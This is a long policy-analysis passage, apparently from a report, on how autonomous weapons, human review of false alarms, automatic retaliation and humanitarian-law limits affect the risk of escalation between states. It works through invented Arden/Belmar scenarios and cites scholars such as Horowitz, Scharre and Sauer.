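Let *p* be the chance that each reviewer recognises a false alarm and holds fire. An exchange starts only if Arden's reviewer misses the error and Belmar's reviewer then fails to realise that Arden fired by mistake. If their judgements are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − *p*)², which is 9 per cent when *p* is 0.7 and 81 per cent when *p* is 0.1. Without reviewers, the false alarm always starts an exchange.

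If only one side has a reviewer, the figure is 30 per cent at *p* = 0.7. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first state to adopt human review. This suggests that a state worried about accidents has a reason to adopt the rule even if its opponent does not.

The formula overstates the protection in one respect, because it gives both reviewers the same *p* when their tasks are different. Arden's reviewer has to notice that nothing was fired, while Belmar's sees a real missile on her screen and has to guess that somebody launched it in error. If *p* is 0.7 for Arden's reviewer and 0.1 for Belmar's, the chance that both fail is 27 per cent, and nearly all the protection comes from Arden's reviewer.

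Human review also does not make up for bad sensors if a crisis lasts long enough to bring many false alarms. If each false alarm has a 9 per cent chance of getting past both reviewers, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent.

The whole result depends on *p*, which nobody has measured in a confrontation between two automated forces. For nuclear systems, the political scientist Michael Horowitz considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026). He has written on both sides of this question and thinks one can argue logically for either.

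### Automation bias and shared data

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, lowers *p*. Horowitz expects it to vary over a technology's life. Users tend to trust a new system too much at first and stop looking for errors. As the system improves, they may then trust it too little, before their confidence may eventually match its performance. If he is right, reviewers would catch the fewest false alarms in the first years after a navy installs a system, when its faults are also least familiar.

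Horowitz and colleagues warn that when software advises leaders on nuclear decisions, accurate results in peacetime may lull people into relying on it in a crisis, for which they have hardly any data. They compare this with fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on Tesla's Autopilot.

Time pressure has a similar effect. Horowitz uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning to argue that speed pushes decision-makers towards intuition. The model treats delay and recognition as separate, but a reviewer with ten minutes will probably have a higher *p* than one with thirty seconds. Horowitz also notes that if software detects a missile launch sooner, the person who has to respond gains time to think. Automating detection while leaving the decision to a person may therefore be safer than keeping both slow.

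A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would have a *p* of 1 but would also miss every real missile, so a high *p* is not enough by itself. Officers who have learned to distrust their system may tend towards this, so training has to improve their overall judgement, not only teach them to doubt the machine. Horowitz is fairly hopeful, arguing that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and have good reason to train early-warning staff against automation bias. But his argument is about nuclear weapons, where a single error could be catastrophic. An army with thousands of cheap drones has less reason to take the same care over each one.

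Shared data also weakens the result, because multiplying the two chances of a miss is valid only if the reviewers err independently. Two officers in the same chain of command who look at the same radar picture may make the same mistakes. If whatever fools one always fools the other, 30 per cent of false alarms get past both at *p* = 0.7, and the second officer adds nothing. In a milder and more realistic case, one false alarm in five is too convincing for anyone to catch, and each officer catches 87.5 per cent of the rest. Each still catches 70 per cent overall, but about 21 per cent get past both.

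Opposing navies use separate radars, but they can still misread the same event, such as an explosion on a merchant ship between them, or buy images from the same satellite company. The remedy in either case is a second source of information, and a second person looking at the first source is no substitute. A rule that only requires a human in the decision does not provide that second source. The clause on understandable interfaces in the CCW text could therefore matter more for escalation than its modest place there suggests, if states read it as covering what operators can check as well as what they can see.

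### Approval, supervision and control through design

In the model so far, a person approves each attack. "Human control" can also mean that a weapon fires unless a supervisor vetoes the shot. Or it can mean control through design, in which people decide beforehand what the weapon may attack and when it must stop, and nobody has to watch it afterwards. Limits on where and for how long the weapon operates are examples of control through design.

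These forms differ in what happens when the person does nothing. When an officer is confused, distracted or cut off, the weapon does not fire if it needs her approval, but does fire if she only has a veto. The table applies each form to the invented exchange above.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | Shots in the first minute | Contact with a person during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
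| Approval of each attack | The weapon does not fire | 2, if reviewers approve everything after 30 seconds | Necessary |
| Supervision with a veto | The weapon fires | 20, if one side's supervisor switches its weapons off after 10 seconds | Necessary |
| Control through design | The weapon fires within its programmed limits | 6, if each side's weapons must stop after three shots | Unnecessary |

A supervisor can't veto a shot fired half a second after the alarm and can only end the exchange once it has begun. A programmed limit ends it sooner but can't distinguish a false alarm from a real one, so the six shots always follow. Approval is the only form of control that can stop the exchange before the first shot, but it takes the most time. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states will allow that time where speed matters. They expect human involvement to shrink to general oversight, with people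 making real decisions only where taking a few minutes to think would not mean defeat.

They therefore want a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons on legal and ethical as well as strategic grounds. They describe its effect on the spiral towards ever faster operations as an "additional benefit", one of the clearest claims of an indirect effect in the literature. They think a voluntary code based on legal reviews and compliance with humanitarian law would do nothing for stability. They also consider an agreement aimed directly at escalation, in which the leading powers would keep their swarms from interacting or agree not to target nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any capable state would accept the loss of military capability. If that is right, a broad ban would require states to accept for humanitarian reasons a limit on speed that they had refused for strategic reasons, even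 though the ban would reduce their capability at least as much.

### Delay and the incentive to strike first

Critics can also use delay as an argument against approval rules. A force that has to wait for approval defends itself more slowly, which makes a surprise attack more rewarding. Suppose an approval rule slows the defences of Belmar's commander, so that she would lose fifteen ships instead of ten if Arden struck first. She would still lose six by striking first herself. Her break-even point is the probability of an attack by Arden above which she would lose fewer ships by striking first. It would fall from 0.6 to 6/15, or 0.4, so a rule meant to prevent accidents would make her quicker to start a war.

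Requiring human approval also burdens the defender more than the attacker. An attacker can approve every shot of its opening salvo the evening before, while the defender has to approve its return fire within seconds. A rule that formally applies to both sides may therefore hardly slow a surprise attack.

The usual reference on the subject, Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), examines how two features of autonomous weapons, higher operating speed and weaker human control over battlefield choices, affect deterrence, crisis instability and escalation in war. Citing that article in 2026, Horowitz describes how countries may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch on warning, before any enemy missile has landed, or give commanders advance permission to fire. A summary of his views in *Risky Business*, from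 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

This supports the critics in one situation, when a slow force faces a fast one. But the fear comes from the opponent's speed, so if a rule slows both sides, neither can overwhelm the other before its leaders have time to think. Leaving both sides fast isn't safe either. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms, which can attack from many directions at once, give a strong incentive to strike first. In the commander's calculation, weapons that reward surprise lowered the break-even point to 0.2, below the 0.4 that results from slowing her defences.

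Who is right therefore depends on whether speed helps the attacker or the defender more. If fast defences reliably beat fast attacks, automation makes waiting safer and the critics are right. Nobody knows which side speed favours in general, and it probably differs between a missile defence at sea and a drone swarm over land.

The reply also depends on both sides actually slowing down, which neither can easily check. Altmann and Sauer concede that even if a state let inspectors see its software, it could change the software back minutes later. They propose "glass boxes" that securely record the sensor data and operator commands before each attack, so that investigators can examine the records if somebody suspects a violation. Such records might deter cheating over the years, but they would be little help to Belmar's commander during a crisis, because she would see them only after an attack.

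How much this matters depends on a country's other forces. Horowitz points out that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence, although the danger grows where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. He expects states confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI. If he is right, slower defences would be less of a problem for the United States than for a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal.

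The objection is strong against a rule that requires human approval for every shot, including shots at incoming missiles, but much weaker against one that requires approval only for attacks on ships, radars and launchers. The narrower rule would slow an attacker's later waves without slowing anyone's interceptors. It would not prevent a carefully planned opening salvo, but neither would any other form of human control if the people in control wanted the war.

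### Communication links as targets

An officer who approves a drone's attacks from two hundred kilometres away needs a communication link to it. Opponents can jam the link, take control of the drone, or trace the transmissions to find it. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they do not need such a link and react faster.

If Arden knows that Belmar's drones cannot fire without human approval, it can stop them from firing by jamming their communications. Belmar knows this too, so in a crisis it has a reason to use its drones before the jamming starts. The satellite or command post that relays an officer's approval may also serve nuclear forces. Sauer describes this overlap between conventional and nuclear systems, known as entanglement, as a danger that autonomous weapons make worse. Sauer also warns that states have become more willing to threaten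 a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on their warning and control systems. The links that human control depends on could add to the same danger. If Arden destroyed a relay to stop a few drones, Belmar's leaders might think that a nuclear attack had begun.

Designers have to decide what a drone does when its communication link fails. If it returns home or holds its fire, an enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link. Programming it to keep attacking removes that weakness, but the drone then becomes fully autonomous and nobody can stop it.

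The replies to this argument vary by weapon. A frigate's crew is next to its gun and needs no radio to control it. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that chains of short, line-of-sight links can carry commands between drones without necessarily revealing their position. Opponents can still interfere with a drone that has no communication link. Sauer cites an American drone that Iran apparently captured in 2011 by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals while it was steering itself. Horowitz and colleagues, discussing nuclear-armed drones, note that an opponent could also plant hostile code through the software that ground crews use for maintenance. Full autonomy would close only some routes for hackers, and the state could no longer recall the weapon.

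Being able to recall a weapon after launch can matter a great deal. Horowitz and colleagues use the example of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo, though they know of no evidence that it chooses its own targets. At a reported 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to get from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Moscow could not call it back, Russian diplomats might spend a day and a half negotiating an end to a war while a nuclear strike was on its way. A recall signal would help, but radio works badly under water and hackers might exploit the channel.

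Dependence on communication links is therefore a weakness of human approval and supervision, mainly for long-range drones and underwater vehicles in heavily jammed areas. States will probably have to rely more on limits built into the weapon in those cases. The objection is weak for crewed ships and fixed batteries, which are involved in many of the cases where two states' forces face each other at close quarters.

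### Automatic retaliation as a threat

Some strategists see an advantage in removing human control over retaliation. Threats to retaliate are often hard to believe, because carrying them out would also hurt the side that made them. If a machine will retaliate even if its owners no longer want it to, an opponent has less reason to hope that they will back down. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that states might automate their nuclear launch procedures, or threaten to, because they believe this would give them such an advantage over an adversary.

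The best-known precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

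In a conventional version of the argument, Belmar announces that its shore battery will fire automatically on any warship that shoots, and Arden's captains become more careful. A rule requiring human approval would remove this option. Automatic fire makes the threat believable, but the battery would also fire in response to false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate attack by Arden during a crisis is 3 per cent if an officer controls the battery and 1 per cent if it is automatic. The chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, and war follows whenever the battery fires in response to one. The total risk with the automatic battery is then about 1 + 5, or 6 per cent. With an officer who stops 70 per cent of false alarms (*p* = 0.7), it is about 3 + 1.5, or 4.5 per cent. If automation bias has reduced her *p* to 0.1, the total is 3 + 4.5, or 7.5 per cent,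 which is higher than with the automatic battery. The case for human control therefore again depends on officers actually checking the alarms.

The threat also works only if Arden believes it, and Arden cannot see the battery's settings. Horowitz observes that leaders generally avoid limiting their own options over escalation, which gives governments another reason for caution. Some may still be tempted, and in a RAND wargame that Sauer cites, forces set to full automatic as a show of resolve caused inadvertent escalation in one case.

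### Defences exempt for speed

Nearly everyone accepts that some defences must fire without approval, because there can be too little time to get it. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 67 seconds, so a 30-second review leaves the gun 37 seconds to stop it. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in 22 seconds, before the review is over. Sauer calls defence against incoming munitions a worthwhile use of autonomy that saves soldiers' lives and raises no humanitarian concern, though he acknowledges that it may add to the general worry about the pace of combat.

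The exempted weapons can still react to each other, and the danger depends on what they fire at. A gun that shoots only at incoming munitions can start an exchange, as Arden's did when its software mistook a drone for a missile. But two such guns cannot keep an exchange going, because neither attacks the other's ship. The exchange can continue only if another weapon attacks ships, aircraft or launchers.

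Such weapons can also count as defensive. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and offence. If the exemption covers these systems, Belmar's battery may fire on the frigate because the frigate fired on the drone. An automatic launcher on the frigate may then fire on the battery, and both governments could call everything they did self-defence.

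Crewed aircraft are another difficulty. Sauer considers a frigate under attack from so many missiles, and possibly aircraft, that its crew can survive only by relying on automatic fire. He thinks that endangering human life in this way could be acceptable in retrospect. That may be ethically sound, but an exemption based on this case would permit the kind of shot that spreads a conflict, because a government is far more likely to retaliate for a dead pilot than for an intercepted missile.

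A narrower exemption would answer most of these worries. Weapons could fire automatically at incoming munitions, but a person would have to approve any shot at the launcher. The drawback for the defender is that a mobile launcher may fire again or move within those thirty seconds. The exemption would not have saved Belmar's drone from a gun that mistook it for a missile. But the shore battery would have had to wait for an officer's approval, and the frigate would still have been afloat when she called to ask what had happened.

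## Theoretical arguments about limits drawn from humanitarian law

Most limits drawn from humanitarian law apply before an autonomous weapon attacks, when engineers test it, lawyers review it and a commander decides where it may search and for how long. An officer who approves each shot, by contrast, has to do so in the middle of a crisis. After an attack, someone must be held accountable for it. In theory, each of these requirements could keep a mistake from growing into a war. It is unclear how often they would, because there are no good public figures on how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target. The examples below therefore use invented error rates.

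### How limits contain a fault

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, deals only with safety. Scharre assumes that a weapon usually works and that its users obey the law, and examines what happens when it fails. Operational risk, in this sense, combines the probability that a weapon attacks something its operator did not intend with the damage it does before somebody can correct it, which Scharre calls its "damage potential". Damage potential rises with the size of the warhead, the number of munitions on board, the rate of fire, the range and the time before a person can step in.

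He compares two real and two hypothetical weapons that attack radars. All four could carry the same seeker with the same fault, so the differences in the table come from how much freedom each weapon has.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before a person can step in | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | One | To attack a particular known or likely radar |
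| Harpy, a loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | One for each munition already launched | To attack whatever radars turn up in an area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Hours | One | To attack each target the drone reports |
| Drone that fires by itself (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | To send the drone out |

The Harpy has over thirty times as long as the HARM to encounter a wrong target. But an operator who launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, because it cannot return. A reusable drone can patrol before any fighting starts, and Scharre thinks that arming it and leaving it free to fire could delegate to it the decision to begin hostilities. In a crisis, it might destroy a radar that would be a legitimate target in war, even though its operator intended no attack.

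Limits on the number of weapons and how long they fly reduce the risk of wrong attacks. If each weapon makes one wrong attack per 1,000 hours of flight on average, the expected number of wrong attacks is one for a hundred weapons flying ten hours each and 0.02 for twenty weapons flying one hour each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent in the first operation and 2 per cent in the second.

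The comparison overstates the benefit of the limits, because the smaller operation also does much less searching. A commander who needs 1,000 weapon-hours could fly twenty weapons for an hour on fifty separate occasions, and the expected number of errors would again be one. Splitting the operation does give her fifty opportunities to stop. If she grounds the weapons after the first flight with an error, the expected number falls to about 0.64, a fairly modest improvement.

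Identical weapons that share software can fail together, as Sauer warned. Scharre writes that when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down.

In a hypothetical case, all the wrong attacks come from a single flaw. In any hour there is a 0.1 per cent chance that something triggers the flaw, and when that happens, every weapon in the air attacks one wrong target.

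| | 100 weapons for 10 hours | 20 weapons for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 1 | 0.02 |
| If errors are independent | 63% chance of at least one, and almost never five or more | 2% chance of one |
| If all errors come from one shared flaw | 1% chance of 100 together | 0.1% chance of 20 together |

The averages are the same in both cases, but Belmar is far less likely to accept a hundred wrong strikes as an accident than one. Incidents are much rarer with the shared flaw, and whether that makes up for their size depends on how Belmar would react to a single wrong strike. The limits still help, since the shorter flight makes a mass failure a tenth as likely and the smaller force makes it a fifth as large. Launching in batches also becomes more valuable, because a commander who sends twenty weapons first and waits exposes only those twenty to the flaw. None of these measures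 removes the shared flaw, and doing so would require different software in different parts of the fleet.

Software can also limit where a weapon may fire. Scharre describes an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases and automatically marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft. It could do the same around an opponent's early-warning radars if a commander asked for it.

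Combat also gives armed forces a reason to make autonomous weapons less predictable. Commanders want to know how their own weapons will behave, but when autonomous weapons fight each other, an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it, according to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons. The Institute expects armed forces to replace simple rules with flexible behaviour that neither side can foresee. In principle, a weapon could be predictable to its owner but not to its enemy, because a navy can study software that its enemy never sees. But a legal duty to understand one's own weapons would still conflict with a strong military incentive, which makes the duty both more useful and less likely to survive a long competition.

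### What reviews and tests can miss

Parties to Additional Protocol I must already review the legality of every new weapon, and these reviews could stop some faulty designs before they reach a ship. The ICRC argues that reviewers can approve a weapon only if they can understand and predict what it does. If a modification changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets, the state must review it again, even if the weapon's own machine learning made the change.

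Testing supplies the evidence for such a review. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fault that testing could catch. Engineers train targeting software on data from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. They keep adjusting it to do well there, which makes it worse in the tropics. Trials in a wider range of places would reveal the problem. Without them, users may not discover it until a war, and perhaps not even then, because it is hard to work out why such software chose a particular target.

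Trials that can detect rare errors also take a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one wrong attack per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours of testing without a wrong attack, because a weapon with exactly that rate would get through 3,000 hours without one only about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). For a rate of one per 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 hours, or about 34 years of continuous flight by one weapon. Simulation can provide these hours, but only for situations that its designers thought to include.

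American engineers could have simulated crossing the date line, but they could not have simulated an opponent's secret software. Scharre adds that opponents look for ways to mislead each other's systems, by feeding them false data or by provoking a reaction they have learned to expect. Image-recognition software is vulnerable to such deception. In one experiment he cites, the software was shown pictures that looked to a person like static or wavy lines, and it identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A third party that wanted Arden and Belmar to fight could search for a pattern that Belmar's battery mistakes for a missile.

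Scharre draws a more general argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" holds that failures will eventually happen in systems with many interacting parts and little slack between them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several minor faults combined within 13 seconds, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Two opposing forces of automated weapons would also have many interacting parts and little slack, and nobody would have designed or tested the two together. The theory gives a good reason to limit the damage from a failure, but it can't be used to estimate how soon or how often failures will occur. Scharre notes that accidents in commercial aviation are rare, although airliners are complex.

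A weapon may work as designed and pass legal review but still be dangerous in a crisis. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Its sensors may have correctly detected gunfire and located the soldiers who fired, so a reviewer who asked whether it could tell soldiers from civilians would be reassured. Because legal review extends beyond humanitarian law, a thorough reviewer could also ask about peacetime patrols, when the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Outsiders can seldom find out whether reviewers ask about this, since most states keep their reviews secret.

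### Explaining and paying for a mistake

If the engineers miss the fault and Arden's gun destroys the drone, Arden has to convince Belmar that nobody intended it. This is easier if a named commander can say what she ordered and there is a record of what the sensors reported. Humanitarian law gives states a reason to have both, because they need them to investigate possible violations. Arden can then explain the shot, disown it and offer compensation.

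In a similar case in 1999, though with a weapon that was not autonomous, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign and killed three people. The United States apologised, blamed a targeting error and paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed an officer. China rejected the explanation and relations suffered badly, but the two countries did not fight. How much the apology helped prevent a conflict is unclear, because China had strong reasons to avoid a war anyway.

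An apology is weak evidence that an attack was accidental, since a state that attacked on purpose can apologise too. Suppose Arden fires on Belmar, and Belmar at first thinks it equally likely that the shot was deliberate or accidental. If 90 per cent of governments would apologise after a real accident and 60 per cent would falsely do so after a deliberate attack, Arden's apology lowers the chance that the shot was deliberate only from 50 to 40 per cent. If half of governments would hand over a sealed record after a real accident and only 5 per cent could fake one after a deliberate attack, such a record alone would lower the chance from 50 to about 9 per cent.

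Most of the benefit therefore comes from showing the opponent a record that is hard to forge, while humanitarian rules mainly give states a reason to keep a record for their own use. Arden's navy may well refuse to show its record, because that would reveal how the gun recognises its targets. Autonomous weapons could also make it more plausible to blame an attack on a malfunction. That would help honest and dishonest governments alike, and after a few false excuses nobody would believe either.

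### Whether a mistaken attack permits self-defence

Belmar's lawyers have to decide whether the shot gives Belmar a right to shoot back. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. An "armed attack" is different from an "attack" in humanitarian law, which Additional Protocol I defines as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A single shot can therefore be an attack under humanitarian law without being an armed attack under the Charter.

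The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, looks first at how serious the attack was. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, it reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from a "mere frontier incident". The loss of one drone would probably not qualify. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, however, the Court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough.

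That case also raised the question of intention. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible. It added that the missile, launched from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that tanker and had only been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. This comes close to describing an autonomous weapon. If an armed attack requires an intention to harm a particular state, an attack that an autonomous weapon makes by mistake is unlikely to count as one.

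William Taft, then legal adviser to the US State Department, argued in *Self-Defense and the Oil Platforms Decision* (2004) that a state may defend itself without showing that the attacker intended to harm that state in particular. His argument has more force for autonomous weapons than for the missile in the Oil Platforms case, because a government that released munitions to choose their own targets could always claim that it had not aimed at anybody in particular.

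The ICRC's view of who decides to attack could narrow that excuse. It argues that a human always makes this decision, and that under humanitarian law each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The ICRC does not apply this reasoning to the Charter, but doing so would mean that the user intends to attack whatever the weapon's settings describe. If Arden's navy had set its gun to destroy every drone within five miles, it could not claim that shooting one down was unintended. It could still make that claim if it had set the gun to fire only at missiles and the software mistook a drone for one.

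Necessity may matter more in practice than intention. Self-defence must be necessary, and in 2003 the Court called this requirement strict and objective, so a sincere but mistaken belief might not satisfy it. Once Arden has switched off the gun, admitted the error and offered to pay, Belmar would struggle to argue that it must fire on the frigate to protect itself. Arden owes reparation in any case, because the general law of state responsibility attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state.

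These legal limits help only a government that has time to consult its lawyers and wants a reason to hold back. A battery that fires after twenty seconds leaves no time for an explanation. The International Court of Justice also cannot restrain anyone during a crisis, since its ruling on the Iranian oil platforms came 15 years after the United States attacked the last of them.

### The weapons that a ban on targeting people leaves out

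The ICRC's proposals would still allow autonomous weapons to hunt submarines. The ICRC argues that a weapon that responds to an enemy submarine's sonar signature or shape is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may well hit fleeing civilians. But the submarine may carry nuclear missiles, which could make hunting it far more dangerous than attacking a truck.

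Nuclear powers hide part of their arsenal, in submarines at sea or on mobile launchers, so that they can still retaliate after a first strike. Suppose a state keeps four missile submarines at sea and an opponent has a 30 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the opponent sinks all four less than 1 per cent of the time. If cheap autonomous hunters raise the chance to 80 per cent, the opponent sinks all four about 41 per cent of the time. The state then has a reason to launch while it still can, which is the danger Posen saw in a conventional war in Europe.

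The Arms Control Association's 2019 article on the laws of war describes early steps in this direction. In 2016 the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency launched Sea Hunter, an uncrewed 132-foot vessel, to search for submarines for months at a time and report them to human operators. Some naval analysts thought hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one destroyer. The article warns that Russia or China might feel pressed to launch if swarms of American drones appeared to threaten their submarines and mobile launchers. Sauer writes in his earlier article for the Arms Control Association that small, stealthy or very low-flying weapons are hard to detect, and that this makes a disarming surprise attack more feasible. Perceiving such a threat is enough to cause instability, whether or not the weapons could carry it out.

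The scenario has weak points. Sea Hunter had crossed an ocean without a crew by 2019, but finding submarines in one is much harder. A government that feared losing its nuclear missiles would probably first send more submarines to sea or move its launchers, because launching the missiles would start the war they are meant to prevent. These steps are also risky, since an opponent may see them as preparations for an attack, but they can be reversed.

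Sea Hunter was designed to find submarines and leave any decision about them to people. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would permit this, and a crewed ship can sink a submarine once a sensor has located it. Autonomous searching therefore poses some of the threat to nuclear forces, and rules on the use of force do not cover searching.

Limiting autonomous weapons to areas without civilians could also steer their use toward the sea, the air and empty country, where nuclear powers hide their forces. Such limits would not necessarily cause more attacks on submarines, since navies would want to hunt them anyway. But the limits would give no protection in the places that matter most for nuclear stability.

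The rules on attack also protect civilian objects but not military targets whose destruction could cause escalation. Scharre recounts that during the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American fighter steered a bomb towards what they thought was a Serbian radar. When the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, the weapons officer diverted the bomb into an empty field with three seconds to go. Humanitarian law requires attackers to cancel an attack when the target turns out to be protected. The crew would have had no comparable duty if the picture had shown a radar that warned a nuclear power of incoming missiles. The proportionality rule may even make such an attack easier to justify, because destroying the radar would bring a large military advantage, and a larger advantage can justify more harm to civilians.

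Humanitarian law's proportionality rule might limit some attacks that risk escalation. The ICRC interprets the rule as covering indirect harm to civilians, however distant in time or place, if the attack would cause it and the attacker could reasonably foresee it. A commander who could foresee that sinking a missile submarine might lead to a nuclear launch would arguably have to count the resulting civilian deaths. The ICRC does not take the argument this far, and opponents would reply that the other government's decision to launch breaks the causal link. They could add that the chance of a launch is too small and uncertain to weigh in any single attack.

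A specific rule would avoid that dispute. Additional Protocol I already protects dams and nuclear power stations from attack, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release forces that cause severe civilian losses. States could write a similar rule for early-warning radars and missile submarines on the same humanitarian grounds. However, the rule would be about targets, so it would have to bind crewed ships as well.

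The scope objection applies only to the ban on targeting people. Limits on duration and number, testing and legal review also cover weapons that attack ships and radars. Weapons that target people can threaten peace too. According to the Future of Life Institute's essay, small armed drones costing $100 each could kill for about $400 per death, allowing for failures and delivery, so $40 million would be enough to kill 100,000 people. The essay also describes such drones as ideal tools for assassination and terror. Killing a leader with an untraceable drone could be more likely to start a war between two states than destroying a radar. A treaty would do little to stop an assassin who was willing to break it, though it might make the drones harder to buy.

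The essay describes attacks between armed forces as "relatively less" concerning because their targets are more likely to be military. Someone worried mainly about war between nuclear powers would reverse that ranking, at least for attacks on submarines and missile launchers.

### Whether lawful weapons make war easier to start

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons could lead to more wars even if they attack only what they should. This challenges the assumption in the arguments so far that preventing wrong attacks is good for peace. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do. They would still replace soldiers who might have died, and a government that expects to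 lose few soldiers faces less opposition to war at home.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the effects of autonomous weapons to depend on the opponent. Against a weaker state, an invasion becomes politically easier, and the victims may turn to terrorism or assassination because they cannot inflict losses on the battlefield. Between equally matched states, small clashes become more common, and any of them could escalate. More capable weapons make this problem worse because governments have to risk fewer soldiers. In their 2025 paper, the researchers add that some governments might seek out a conflict to test weapons whose performance they cannot judge in peacetime.

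The Future of Life Institute's essay extends the argument to civilian deaths. According to the essay, the United States has been fairly willing to strike targets in certain other countries and would hesitate even less if its weapons killed fewer bystanders. This version of the argument is more awkward for humanitarian law because sparing bystanders is one of the law's main purposes.

The essay also weighs the *N* soldiers saved by replacing them with machines against an increase *d* in the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people. Expected deaths rise overall if *d* × *M* is greater than *N*. With 50,000 soldiers saved and a billion deaths in a nuclear war, this happens when *d* exceeds 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a small increase in the risk of nuclear war can outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. It does not show that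 autonomous weapons raise that risk, and if they lowered it by the same amount, the same number of expected deaths would count in their favour.

One reply is that autonomy adds little, because remotely piloted drones, cruise missiles and, before them, artillery already kept soldiers out of danger. A rule requiring a human operator to control every drone would still leave that operator safe in a bunker. Lower risk to soldiers also helps defenders. A government's promise to protect an ally is more believable if it can do so without sending its own soldiers to die, and this may deter an attack.

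A clash with few casualties can also be easier to end. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. One case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a clash between machines can start easily and still stop early.

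The risk of a major war depends on how often clashes start and how often they become wars. If two states have a 2 per cent chance of a clash in a given year and one clash in ten becomes a war, the yearly risk of war is 0.2 per cent. If autonomous weapons double the chance of a clash but only one in twenty-five becomes a war, because fewer people die in the first exchange, the risk falls to 0.16 per cent. If they quadruple the chance of a clash and still only one in twenty-five becomes a war, the risk rises to 0.32 per cent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a plausible case that clashes would become more common, but their conclusion also depends on how many would become wars, which is much less certain.

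Humanitarian rules would have only a limited influence on civilian and military deaths. They could make the use of force more acceptable by reducing civilian deaths. They would not be the reason fewer soldiers die, since governments want to save soldiers' lives with or without a treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might even leave some obstacles to invasion in place, because an army would still need soldiers or remote operators to fight infantry in a city. The 2024 paper proposes going further by requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. Humanitarian law contains no such requirement, and governments that buy autonomous weapons to keep their soldiers alive are unlikely to accept one.

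## Wargames and experiments

Whether a clash between machines grows into a war depends on how people react to it, which researchers can study through wargames and survey experiments. In a wargame, players act as a government or a headquarters and decide what to do as a crisis scenario develops. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one version of a short account of a crisis and says what they think or would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that researchers run many times to draw inferences. A game played once or twice can show how its players reasoned, but not how often other players would reach the same result.

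Players also have nothing at stake, and they arrive expecting something to do. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". Teams in a game therefore probably open fire more often than governments would. Differences between groups that played under different conditions are more informative, because both groups have the same bias.

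### RAND's single game

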